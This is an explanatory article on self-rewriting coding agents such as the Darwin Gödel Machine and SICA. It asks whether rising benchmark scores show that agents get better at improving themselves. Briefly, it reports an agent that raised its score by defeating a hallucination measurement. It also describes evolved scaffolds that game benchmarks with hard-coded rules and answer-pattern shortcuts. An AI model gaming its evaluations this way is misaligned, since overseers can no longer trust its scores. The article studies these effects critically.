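# Does better coding make an AI agent better at improving itself?

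## How coding agents rewrite themselves, and what they assume

A self-improving coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write and repair software, including its own code. Researchers run it in a cycle in which the agent produces a changed copy of itself, the copy takes a programming test, and copies that do well produce further copies. In 2025 two research groups showed that this cycle can more than double an agent's test score without a person writing any of the changes.

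The larger hope behind this work is that improvements will compound. An agent that has become a better programmer should also be better at programming its successor, which should in turn be better at programming the next one. The designers of the best-known system describe this link between coding skill and self-improvement as an assumption. If it is wrong, a rising test score may only mean that a search through many variants found some better ones.

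### The model and the program around it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test on its own, so a surrounding program has to do that for it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the scaffold, and other papers call it a harness. It consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. A simple scaffold runs a loop in which it sends the model a task and a list of tools, the model replies with one action, such as a command to run, and the scaffold executes the command and sends back the output. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer. The model and scaffold together make an agent, and an agent whose tools let it read, write and run code is a coding agent.

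The scaffold can greatly affect a model's performance. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved 2.7% of a set of software repair tasks in an early scaffold and 28.3% in a better one.

There are therefore two ways to improve an agent. One is to retrain the model, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training. The other is to leave the model frozen and rewrite the scaffold, which Ren and colleagues describe as usually faster and easier to reverse. Self-rewriting coding agents use the second method. A scaffold is made of ordinary program files, the kind coding agents already edit.

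### What the benchmarks ask for

A benchmark is a fixed set of automatically graded tasks, and an agent's score is the share it solves. The experiments on self-rewriting agents mainly use two benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified holds 500 repair jobs from 12 open-source Python projects. Each job comes from an issue (a bug report or request on the code-sharing site GitHub) that the project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. It never sees the tests used to grade it. Some of these tests fail until the right repair is made. Others already pass, and check that the repair doesn't break other parts of the project. The agent gets credit only if all the tests pass.

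In one task, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1) because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test calls the function on that input and checks the result. The 93 software developers who screened the 500 tasks for OpenAI judged that 196 would take a programmer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

Polyglot, a benchmark from the coding tool Aider, consists of 225 difficult exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the standard rules allow the model a second attempt after it has seen which tests its first attempt failed. The agent mostly writes each solution from scratch in a single file, whereas a SWE-bench repair may change several files in a large existing project.

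### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical agent, so the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes each change and then tests it on a benchmark. "Darwin" refers to breeding. The system keeps a growing archive of agent versions, and almost any of them can become the parent of a new one.

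The archive starts with a single, deliberately simple agent that has two tools. One runs shell commands. The other views and edits files, but it can only display whole files and can only edit a file by overwriting all of it.

A round begins with a weighted draw for the parent. An agent's weight is the product of two terms,

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is its benchmark score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. A childless agent with a score of 50% has a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent with a score of 20% has about 0.047, so the draw picks the stronger one roughly ten times as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, about level with the weaker one. The formula thus spreads the search over agents that have had few chances, and a low score never rules an agent out.

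The system next diagnoses a failure by giving a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed, along with the parent's source code, its failed repair, the hidden tests and their results. The model must propose one change to improve the agent's general coding ability and write it up as a GitHub issue. So o1 decides what to change about the parent, although the paper's main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models then available, and they see no obstacle in principle to giving the agent this job too.

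The parent then receives the issue like any benchmark task, except that the repository to change is its own code. It implements the new feature, and the modified agent is the child.

The system first tests each child on 10 benchmark tasks to check that it can still edit a codebase, and discards those that cannot. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents passed this check. Those that pass attempt 50 more tasks. If a child solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive, the system tests it on another 140 to measure its score more precisely. Each child that was not discarded enters the archive with its score, its parent stays there too, and the next round begins. The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

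One of the most productive changes in the SWE-bench run was to the editing tool. Agent 24 dropped the command that overwrote whole files and gained one that replaces an old passage with a new one, but only if the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. The model could then change three lines without reproducing the several hundred others. Agent 24 scored 40.5%, and a large part of the later archive descends from it. Agent 6 had pursued the same goal by keeping the old command and adding options for edits by line or by fragment, and it scored 23.3%. How the parent agent implemented the idea evidently mattered a good deal. Other changes on the path to the best agent made it try again when a repair had changed only test files, and made it write several candidate repairs and choose among them by running the project's existing tests.

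### The results, and a simpler system

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on the subset of up to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot set, with one attempt per problem, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues compared this agent with the strongest open-source agent whose SWE-bench result the benchmark's own team had reproduced. That agent, which people had designed, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, so the DGM came close to it from a much simpler starting point.

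The models date from 2024 and early 2025. In the SWE-bench experiment, the agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to solve tasks and to rewrite themselves. In the Polyglot experiment, they used Claude to rewrite themselves and OpenAI's smaller o3-mini to solve tasks. Three runs on a small Polyglot subset had an average final score of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result there does not depend on one lucky run. The SWE-bench figure comes from a single run.

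These scores are out of date as measures of what AI can do. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a best score of 80.9% and advised developers to switch to another benchmark, because new models had increasingly been trained on material from the tasks. The DGM's figures are still useful as a before-and-after comparison. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the rise from 20.0% to 50.0% has to come from the scaffold, apart from any luck in picking the highest of a set of noisy scores.

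The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, also keeps an archive of past versions. The best agent so far always makes the next change, so there is no random draw and no branching. That agent reviews the earlier results in the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it, whereas the DGM uses o1 to choose what to change. Benchmark scores make up half of each agent's rating, and low cost and speed make up a quarter each.

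Over 15 rounds, SICA's score on a fixed random sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The score was 47% after nine rounds, fell to 27% after thirteen and reached 53% after fourteen. With 50 tasks, each one is worth two points. The starting score was low because each task had a five-minute limit, and Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to features that made file editing faster and cheaper. Such features let an agent finish more tasks in time, even if it is no better at working out what is wrong with a program. The agents also struggled to come up with new ideas, and their later proposals were often variations on their first ones.

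### Two roles and one score

An agent in this kind of system acts as a solver when it works on benchmark tasks and as an improver when it changes a scaffold. Some earlier work kept these roles in separate programs. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, a 2024 method that both the DGM and SICA groups compared with their own, a fixed improver designs one solver after another. The DGM and SICA use the same code for both roles, so whatever the agent gains as a solver is also available when it acts as an improver.

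Neither system directly measures how good an agent is at producing better agents. Both infer it from how well the agent solves benchmark tasks. Zhang and colleagues explicitly call it "a key assumption" that "an increase in performance on coding benchmarks indicates better coding capabilities", from which they infer a "better ability to self-modify and self-improve". They repeat the assumption in their conclusion, reasoning that an agent has to modify a codebase to modify itself.

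The same authors are less careful in their discussion of earlier work, where they write that better task performance in the DGM "directly reflects" a greater ability to self-improve. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary for general readers from the company where several of them work, presents it as a finding that a system with higher coding scores "has also gotten better at improving itself". Robeyns and colleagues say only that later steps may build on gains in coding, "hopefully compounding". *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the DGM so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that generates new agents, states explicitly that recursive improvement in the original system depends on "alignment between coding performance and self-modification ability".

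The assumption links two skills. Coding skill is how well an agent solves programming tasks that others set. Self-modification skill is how well it changes its own scaffold so that later versions perform better. The coupling between them is how much a gain in coding skill improves self-modification skill.

Gains compound, meaning that earlier gains make later ones larger or faster, only if the solver's progress also makes the improver better. Suppose an improver adds one point to the solver's score each round. If the improver itself stays the same, ten rounds add ten points, and in practice fewer, because the easy changes go first. If each round's progress also makes the improver 10% more effective, the second round adds 1.1 points, the third adds 1.21, and ten rounds add nearly 16, with the gap widening from there. The numbers are invented, but the difference between steady and accelerating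 growth is general.

A search of that sort can still get a long way, since the archive preserves every lucky change for later agents to build on. When Zhang and colleagues had the starting agent make all the changes, the best result on SWE-bench was still 39.0%. A score that climbs over many rounds is therefore what one would expect to see with or without compounding. To get from the score to compounding takes a chain of four steps, any of which could fail while the others hold:

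1. A higher benchmark score means greater coding skill. It might instead come from chance in a small sample of tasks, or from beating a time limit.
2. Greater coding skill brings greater self-modification skill. This is the coupling. The string-replacement tool is a favourable case, because an agent needs to edit files in both roles. A routine for choosing among several bug fixes may do less for an agent that has to redesign its own tools.
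3. Greater self-modification skill leads to better descendants. An agent has to become a parent for its skill as an improver to count, and both systems select parents by how they perform as solvers. A gifted improver with a mediocre score gets few chances in the DGM and none in SICA.
4. Better descendants make the gains compound. For that, each generation's advantage as an improver has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding another useful change to a scaffold whose underlying model stays the same.

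## The argument that self-modification is a coding task

Zhang and colleagues support the link between coding skill and self-modification skill with a short argument:

1. An agent's scaffold is a repository of program code.
2. Changing that repository is a coding task.
3. An agent with a higher benchmark score is better at coding tasks.
4. Therefore an agent with a higher benchmark score is better at changing itself.

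The first two premises are hard to dispute. The survey by Ren and colleagues singles out software engineering for the same reason, that in this field the agent is itself software. Zhang and colleagues adopt the second premise by defining self-improvement as a coding task in which the agent modifies the design of its own components.

The third premise is weaker, because "coding tasks" is a broad class, and an agent can improve at most of them without improving at one particular kind. For example, over SICA's 15 rounds, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 34 points, while its score on LiveCodeBench, whose problems resemble those of programming competitions, rose by only six, from 65% to 71%. After four rounds, the SWE-bench Verified score had more than doubled, while the LiveCodeBench score had fallen to 54%. Robeyns and colleagues used only 50 questions from each benchmark, so a few points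 either way may be chance, but the gap between the two gains is much larger than that.

The conclusion therefore follows only if solving the benchmark tasks requires the same skills as self-reflection and self-modification, a stronger premise that *Hyperagents* states explicitly.

### What the two jobs share

Coding and self-modification clearly share some skills. An agent that cannot edit files reliably cannot modify itself at all, and one that breaks its own editing tool can no longer repair it. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, almost half of the new agents failed the check for basic editing.

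The overlap goes beyond that minimum. For example, the best agent's retry feature is in the part of the DGM's program that handles both coding tasks and self-modification. If an attempt changes nothing, or changes only test files, the program restores the original code and starts again, up to three attempts in all. An agent with this feature therefore gets the same retries when it tries to modify itself.

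Self-modification is in one respect easier than a SWE-bench task. The main code of the DGM's agent fits into a single prompt, whereas a SWE-bench task requires the agent to navigate a large project that other people wrote.

### Five steps of a self-modification

Editing code is only one part of self-modification. A full round has five steps: reading the evidence on how the agent performs, diagnosing a weakness, choosing a change, implementing it and judging the result.

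On SWE-bench, an agent reads a bug report, source code and the output of any tests it runs. To improve itself, it would have to read long logs of its own model replies and tool calls and compare them across many tasks, because a single failure is weak evidence of what usually goes wrong. The benchmark requires reading code and error messages but not making this kind of comparison.

An agent that improves itself must diagnose its own weaknesses, and SWE-bench tests a version of this skill. Each issue describes a symptom, such as SymPy crashing on a certain input, and the agent must trace it to the faulty lines. It can usually reproduce the fault by running the program again. An agent's own failures are harder to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the output vary, so an agent may fail a task once and solve it on the next try. A failure could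 come from a prompt, a tool, a limit of the model or bad luck. Polyglot offers less practice in diagnosis because its exercises mostly ask for new code.

**Choosing a change.** The two jobs differ most in how the change is chosen. A benchmark task comes with a description of what needs fixing, and the hidden tests check only that fix. In self-modification, the agent has to find the problem itself, choose one of many possible changes to its scaffold, and predict how the model will respond. Zhang and colleagues point out that this response is hard to predict, since a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another.

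In a second SICA experiment, the agent tried to improve its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It added working components meant to make the model reason more systematically, but its scores barely changed. One of the agent's models, o3-mini, scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond by itself, while the whole agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added components interrupted the reasoning that such models learn in training. If so, the problem was the choice of what to build, and better programming would not have helped.

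**Implementing the change.** This step matches the benchmark closely, above all SWE-bench, where a repair may run across several existing files.

On a coding benchmark, an agent gets some practice in checking whether its code works. But judging whether a new scaffold is better is a statistical question that takes many test runs to answer. In the DGM and SICA, the agent doesn't have to do this, because the surrounding system runs the benchmark and compares the scores.

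A system can filter new versions of an agent without using benchmark scores. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that ignores task results while its agents evolve and checks only that each new version is structurally valid and still runs. In tests of transfer between benchmarks, its agents averaged 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot. ELITE's search rule does not need the third premise because it does not use task scores as a stand-in for self-modification skill. However, ELITE's gains can compound only if its agents become better at improving themselves.

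An agent can also modify itself in the middle of a benchmark task. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes one, Live-SWE-agent, that starts with a minimal scaffold and extends it while working on an issue. Its benchmark score then partly reflects how well it chooses and builds its own tools. The DGM and SICA keep the two activities apart, and they divide the five steps differently:

| Step | Does SWE-bench exercise it? | Who does it in the DGM? | Who does it in SICA? |
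|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the evidence | Partly | A separate model, o1 | The agent |
| Diagnosing the weakness | Partly | o1 | The agent |
| Choosing a change | Hardly | o1 | The agent |
| Implementing it | Yes | The agent | The agent |
| Judging the result | Hardly | The benchmark | The benchmark |

### A fixed procedure writes the instructions

The DGM's agents do only one of the five steps themselves. Zhang and colleagues wrote the prompt that o1 follows for the first three, and no agent can change it. The prompt describes how the agent's code is organised and includes practical advice, such as keeping tools general enough for any repository and avoiding loops that might never end. Following it, o1 writes a GitHub issue and a suggestion for how to implement the change. The agent receives both, so part of the technical design is already done when it starts.

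*Hyperagents* describes this step as handcrafted and as a bottleneck on the DGM's capacity to improve itself. Its own system starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase, and the agent decides what to change. The DGM's prompt matters a great deal outside programming. On a task of predicting which research papers a conference accepted, the DGM's median test score was 0 with the original prompt and 59% after the researchers rewrote it for the task.

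This arrangement makes the coupling assumption safer because the work left to the agent is close to what SWE-bench tests. An agent that gets better at turning an issue into working code should also get better at carrying out o1's proposals. The score gap between the two versions of the editing tool suggests that this skill matters.

It also limits what the coupling can achieve, because the same model with the same prompt keeps choosing the agents' changes, however good the agents become. Better coding can make more of o1's ideas work, but it cannot make o1 better at coming up with them. In SICA, the agent does the first three steps as well, so SICA could gain more than the DGM if skill at solving benchmark tasks carried over to those steps. But benchmarks exercise those steps least.

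### Different models for solving and modifying

The argument also assumes that the agent whose score rises is the agent that makes the next change. This was true of the DGM's SWE-bench run but not of its Polyglot run, where Claude made the changes and o3-mini solved the tasks. Zhang and colleagues split the roles to speed up the experiment and avoid limits on their use of Claude. Both models used the same scaffold, so a rising score showed that the scaffold was getting better for o3-mini, but not whether Claude benefited too.

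Zhang and colleagues also tested the first and the best scaffold from this run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the solver. The score on the full benchmark rose from 32.0% with the first to 33.3% with the best, a difference of three exercises out of 225. They cite this as a sign that the improvements carry over to other models. It seems less favourable to the coupling between coding and self-improvement, because o3-mini's score had more than doubled while Claude, the model making the changes, hardly improved on the same exercises. Claude may have become better at improving the agent in ways that Polyglot does not test, but the rise in o3-mini's score would not be evidence of that.

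*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to the DGM that chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. In both main comparisons, a larger model modified the agents and a smaller one solved the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, these were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. For Polyglot, they were the 480-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-Coder. Wang, Piękos and colleagues used the same split when they ran the DGM and SICA for comparison. They chose a cheaper model for solving because a search involves far more benchmark tasks than self-modifications, so this saves a lot of money.

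They later gave their best agent GPT-5 as its solver, and it solved 57% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300. A human-designed agent they compared it with scored 56.7%. That is a good result for the scaffold. To learn whether the search had made GPT-5 a better programmer, one would compare the starting and final scaffolds with GPT-5 in both.

Cost is only part of the reason researchers keep the stronger model for the improver. Robeyns and colleagues observe that smaller models can solve many of their benchmark tasks, but that improving the agent is long, complicated work that needs a powerful model. A SICA benchmark task has a five-minute limit, whereas one round of self-modification may take the main agent about an hour. This is compatible with the argument, because self-modification might be a harder task of the same kind. But the argument then requires success on short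 tasks to predict success on a much longer one.

### Poems and robots

*Hyperagents* tests the argument by imagining a self-improving agent that has to write poems, in a system that keeps the versions that write the best ones. Selecting for better poetry would not necessarily make the agent better at rewriting its own code. The DGM avoids this problem only because its test and its method of self-improvement both involve programming.

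The paper accepts the assumption for coding. It argues that solving benchmark problems and self-modification are both coding tasks, so better benchmark performance directly reflects a better ability to produce effective self-modifications. It predicts that the assumption will fail in other fields, where the skills for solving tasks may differ from those needed to analyse failures, propose improvements and implement them.

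That list of skills also weakens the concession, because only the last of the three is plainly programming. Analysing an agent's failures and thinking of a better design are different skills from fixing a bug in SymPy, even though all of them concern software. A coding benchmark differs from the poetry case only in degree, since it exercises programming fully and the other two skills in part, while a poetry test exercises none of the three.

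In one task in *Hyperagents*, an agent has to write a reward function, a short piece of Python that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot so that the robot can learn from the scores. The answer is code, but *Hyperagents* counts the task as lying outside coding. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to reward. For example, a function that rewards only height teaches the robot to stand tall, even though it could get higher by jumping. An agent could become good at such decisions without learning how to restructure a repository. Whether a task's answer is code is therefore a poor guide to how well the task prepares an agent to modify itself.

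### Why the Gödel machine needs no such assumption

The theoretical machine after which the DGM is named avoids the whole difficulty. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows of its environment, and its goal. A typical goal is to maximise

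u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life and E stands for the expected value. The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new code, which may replace any part of the old program, including the proof searcher.

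The right-hand side includes both the current code's performance and the expected reward from continuing to search, since the machine may find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is worth more than waiting for an alternative. This holds only if the axioms are consistent, and only relative to the goal they describe.

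The left-hand side likewise counts everything the new code will do, including rewriting itself again. As an invented example, suppose one rewrite adds five points to a score immediately and has no other effect, while another adds nothing now but makes each of the next ten rewrites worth one point more, for a total of ten. A system that selects by current score would choose the first. A Gödel machine that maximizes the final score would choose the second if it could prove the effect. It doesn't have to assume that code that performs well now will also be good at rewriting itself later, because it counts both in the same sum.

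A machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change will help must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory while searching for proofs. A coding agent faces a more basic obstacle, because nobody can derive from axioms how a large language model will respond to a new tool.

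The Gödel machine's proof covers all future reward, including the reward from later self-modifications. The DGM replaces this proof with a benchmark score, which measures only how well the agent solves tasks today, so it relies on the coupling assumption for the rest. Wang and colleagues make this gap explicit by restating the Gödel machine for coding agents. In their version, only the final agent's score counts, and each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, while proofs use none. The machine accepts or rejects a new agent based on the final score expected if the search continues from that agent. They observe that the DGM and SICA "explicitly or implicitly" use the current benchmark score as a sign of that potential.

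### How far the argument reaches

Ordinary coding and self-modification both involve editing and implementation, so better coding probably helps an agent improve itself somewhat, at least while it still makes mistakes when changing its own code. How much it helps depends on why self-modifications usually fail. Suppose that a self-modification helps only when the idea is good and the code works, that 20% of ideas are good, and that 50% of implementations work. Then 10% of attempts succeed. If better coding raises the share of working implementations to 90%, the success rate rises to 18%. Perfect coding would raise it to 20%, and any further gain would require better ideas.

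In this invented case, the coupling is strong at first and then fades. It would last longer if progress on benchmark tasks also improved the agent's ideas, and it would matter less from the start if most implementations already worked. A change could even raise the benchmark score while making the agent worse at improving itself, for instance by fitting its workflow so closely to short bug reports that it handles open-ended jobs badly. Self-modification is a coding task in all these cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out how often self-modifications fail, at which step, and whether agents with higher scores fail less.

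## Whether a higher benchmark score means better coding

A higher benchmark score is weaker evidence than it seems that an agent has gained coding skill it could use to modify itself. A new scaffold can raise the score without making the agent better at programming in general.

A higher benchmark score may come from a better fit to the search tasks, which are the benchmark tasks that the system uses to propose and select changes. For example, a rule to keep every repair short will help if the search tasks need short repairs, but may do harm elsewhere. When a system tests dozens of agents on the same tasks and picks the highest scorer, part of that agent's lead is also due to chance. In the DGM's Polyglot run, Zhang and colleagues measured a rise from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on all 225 exercises. By subtraction, the best agent solved about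 29% of the other 175, a gain of roughly 14 points, compared with 24 points on the exercises used in the search.

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, calculate how much evidence would rule out such luck. Suppose a system compares up to K candidates with the current agent in each of T rounds, using m new tasks each time. The chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help stays below δ if the system accepts only changes whose measured gain exceeds

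√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m).

With one candidate per round, 80 rounds and a 5% risk of error, a change would have to gain about 50 points on 60 tasks, or 10 points on 1,500 tasks. This bound is cautious, and less would often be enough. But it also requires new tasks in every round, whereas the DGM reuses the same ones.

An agent can also raise its score by spending more computation on each task. An agent that solves a task in 40% of attempts will solve it at least once in three independent attempts 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If it can tell which attempt worked, its score nearly doubles, although each attempt is no better than before. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent does something similar when it writes several candidate repairs and picks one. Its users get more bugs fixed, but they might have gotten much of that benefit by running the original agent several times.

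An agent can also raise its score by defeating the measurement. One did so in a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up.

### Moving evolved agents to other tasks and models

One check on fitting is to test an evolved scaffold on a different benchmark or with a different model. Zhang and colleagues did both:

| Scaffold evolved on | What they changed for the test | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
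|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Benchmark: Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Benchmark: SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench | Model: o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The scaffold from the SWE-bench run transferred well. On Polyglot, it scored within two points of the scaffold evolved there, although the search that produced it used no Polyglot exercises. Overfitting to SWE-bench would not easily explain that result. The scaffold also improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score more than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search. With the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the crude editing tool was limiting both models.

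The scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred poorly. It raised the score on SWE-bench by 4.5 points, and raised the Polyglot score of either Claude model by little more than one point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved 32.0% of the Polyglot exercises with the starting scaffold, more than o3-mini solved with the evolved one. The search may therefore have mostly fixed difficulties with the original tools that o3-mini had and Claude did not. Transfer between programming languages went better. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on exercises in all the languages.

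The DGM's successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, started from a stronger agent. During 8,000 task evaluations, its score on the full SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on SWE-bench Lite, with the same model solving the tasks, and left out the 93 tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. On the remaining 207, the first agent scored 34.8% and the best scored 40.1%. The gain on these unseen but very similar tasks was about two thirds as large, though the difference is only 11 tasks and chance could account for some of it.

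Transfer tests do not separate better coding from extra computation, because a scaffold that makes several attempts will make them on any benchmark.

### The same budget without evolution

Researchers can separate the two by giving the starting agent the same amount of computation and seeing how far it gets. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The comparison used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with a starting scaffold whose only tool was for running commands.

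Each method had a budget of five rounds. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts at a task and picks one. Sequential refinement also makes five attempts, but each builds on a summary of the one before. Scaffold evolution attempts every task once per round and uses the results to revise a single scaffold for all of them. The researchers ran scaffold evolution with an existing system, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), after switching off a component that searches outside sources for scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark. They also tried revising the scaffold separately for each task.

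In one experiment the agents had no access to the tests, so they had to judge their own work. The starting agent averaged 68.2% with a single attempt. Parallel sampling raised this to 72.3% and sequential refinement to 69.3%, while scaffold evolution lowered it to 67.4%. GPT-5.4 dropped the most, from 75.3% to 69.7%, as its scaffold evolved. Revising the scaffold task by task reached 71.8%.

In another experiment, the agents could use the tests both as feedback and to choose the final answer. A single attempt with the evolved scaffold averaged 69.7%, up from 67.6%, while parallel sampling reached 82.0%. That comparison favors sampling, which gets five attempts and uses the tests to identify a correct one. A fairer comparison counts a task as solved for any method if one of its five attempts succeeds. On that measure, evolution still came last at 79.0%, behind sampling at 82.0% and refinement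 at 87.1%. Most of evolution's apparent gain came from having several attempts.

An evolved scaffold, however, can be reused on new tasks, whereas repeated sampling has to start over on each one. To test this advantage, Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose the best version using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

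This negative result is serious but narrow. The search lasted five rounds, compared with 80 in the DGM, and each test task is worth almost three points. The models already solved most of the benchmark with one simple tool, so a better scaffold could improve less than in the DGM. Wang, Zhu and colleagues offer the same explanation, and they found large gains where the scaffold matters more. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its scaffold during play raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same number of actions. The model wrote itself tools for comparing screens and mapping the game. The result shows what a scaffold can add, but each one was adapted to a single game and might not help elsewhere.

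### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, go further and estimate how much of a gain comes from each source. They start with the scores of the original and evolved scaffolds on the search tasks and construct two more versions for comparison. One is the original scaffold with as much computation as the evolved one uses. The other is the evolved scaffold with its shortcuts removed. An AI agent looks for rules that exploit a pattern in the benchmark, such as fixed answers or lists of where objects usually are, and disables them while leaving everything else in place. A person reviews both constructions. If S is the score, the three parts are:

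- **Extra computation:** S(original, matched computation) − S(original)
- **Overfitting:** S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts removed)
- **Remainder:** S(evolved, shortcuts removed) − S(original, matched computation)

In one SWE-bench run, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks with an evolved scaffold, a gain of 27.1 points. The new scaffold warned the model when an edit had not changed any file, which is useful in any project. It also warned that a repair was too large if it added 12 lines or deleted eight, thresholds that came from the search tasks. Removing the size rule lost three tasks, or 23% of the gain. The evolved scaffold also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original, so Ding and colleagues gave the original agent three attempts per task instead of two, which accounted for another three tasks of the gain. Neither the size rule nor the extra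 attempts accounted for the remaining seven tasks, or 54% of the gain.

They applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system. In 21 of these the gain was statistically significant, and on average 54% of it came from overfitting and 14% from extra computation. The benchmarks differed enormously, as averages over the individual results show:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
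|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding varied associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

On ALFWorld, one scaffold grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and reached a perfect score without calling the language model, using hard-coded household rules instead. On LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option saying that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. It was the right answer in all 21, and all three evolution systems found the pattern. On CREATE, which rewards many different answers, one scaffold made 20 model calls per question.

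These cases also show why a separate set of test tasks is not always enough. The LiveMath shortcut worked on the test questions too. One small model correctly answered all 53 questions that had the telltale option, but only 22 of the other 71. The ALFWorld program scored 93.3% on new games because those games followed the same rules.

SWE-bench offers fewer shortcuts of this kind, probably because its tasks come from different bugs in large projects and have no answer in common. Its 90% remainder is the most encouraging figure in the study for whether coding agents really improve. But that figure is an upper limit, because the method can only remove shortcuts that the reviewing agent finds, and the remainder also includes any luck in choosing the scaffold that scored best. Two of the five SWE-bench scaffolds had a remainder of 100%, on gains of only four and six search tasks, and then did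 worse than the original on 50 unseen tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study, gained nothing on SWE-bench.

Choosing the final scaffold by its score on separate validation tasks raised the average SWE-bench result on unseen tasks by 8.5 points. But across the four benchmarks, the gain on unseen tasks was still smaller than the original gain on the search tasks in 14 of 16 cases.

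### Gains that survive, and gains that do not

Some systems retain more of their gains on new tasks. *HarnessBank* (2026) reports significant improvements on six benchmarks with a frozen 27-billion-parameter model, using test tasks kept sealed until the search was over. On three benchmarks, the gain on these unseen tasks was 86% to 92% of the gain on the search tasks, and on two it was larger. The lowest figure was 65%, for LiveCode, which had the largest gain on the search tasks. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts also rose, so the agents had not merely become more consistent. *RRSI* (2026) describes another search designed to produce lasting gains. It removes task-specific logic before scoring a change and requires the change to beat a baseline adjusted for noise.

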